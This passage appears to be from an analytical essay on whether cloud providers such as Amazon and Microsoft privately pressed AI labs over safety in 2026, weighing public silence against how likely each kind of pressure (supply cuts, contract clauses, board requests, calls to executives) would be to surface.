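Providers can have reasons other than indifference for staying silent in public. During the Pentagon dispute, one investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame matters, and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. After the Fable shutdown, Amazon would not confirm that it had spoken to officials. A spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, according to Business Recorder. In McCahery and colleagues' survey, too, far more investors had talked to managers privately than had criticised a company in public.

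The more likely a private request was to become known, the more strongly the silence suggests that none was made. For example, someone might initially think it equally likely that Microsoft did or did not press OpenAI for changes after the July break-in. If such pressure had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by December, hearing nothing should lower their estimate that it occurred only from 50 to 44 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent.

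Some kinds of pressure would be much harder to hide than others.

| What a provider might do | Where it would show | What has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to sell a new model | Its cloud's list of models, on launch day | No refusal reported in these disputes |
| Cut off servers | Service failures, later revenue and filings | No cut reported |
| Add a safety condition to a contract or loan | Share prospectuses and published contracts, unless blacked out | Commercial conditions only |
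| Ask a board for changes | Minutes, if a lawsuit or inspection request brings them out | No minutes from these disputes |
| Call a chief executive | Leaks, or testimony years later | Jassy's talks with Amodei in March; Amazon's notice to Anthropic in June |

No cut in supply is known, which is strong evidence that no provider made a large one over safety. Customers would have noticed one, and Microsoft's income from OpenAI was higher in the quarter of the July disclosure than its average over the previous year.

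The filings also make a powerful safety clause unlikely. Anthropic had to describe its main supply contracts to investors before it listed in November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure. A clause letting Amazon withdraw servers after a failed safety test would have been an obvious risk to mention. Press accounts of the prospectus describe minimum payments, cancellation for a material breach and financing tied to computing capacity, but no such clause. A minor clause, such as a duty to notify Amazon of a break-in, could easily be in a part that Anthropic redacted or reporters left out.

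Minutes and testimony usually become public late, if at all. Many of the known messages between Microsoft and OpenAI from 2022 and 2023 came out in the 2026 trial. That trial ended in May, before Amazon's warning and OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not show how providers reacted to either. If another lawsuit reveals messages from summer 2026 after a similar delay, the public may not see them until about 2030.

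Leaks reveal events faster, but selectively. Reporters learned of Jassy's warning about Fable within two days, and of his meeting with Hegseth soon after it took place. Both conversations involved government officials, who had their own reasons to talk. If an Amazon engineer asked an Anthropic engineer to fix a test environment, the request might leave a few emails, and neither company would gain much by publishing them.
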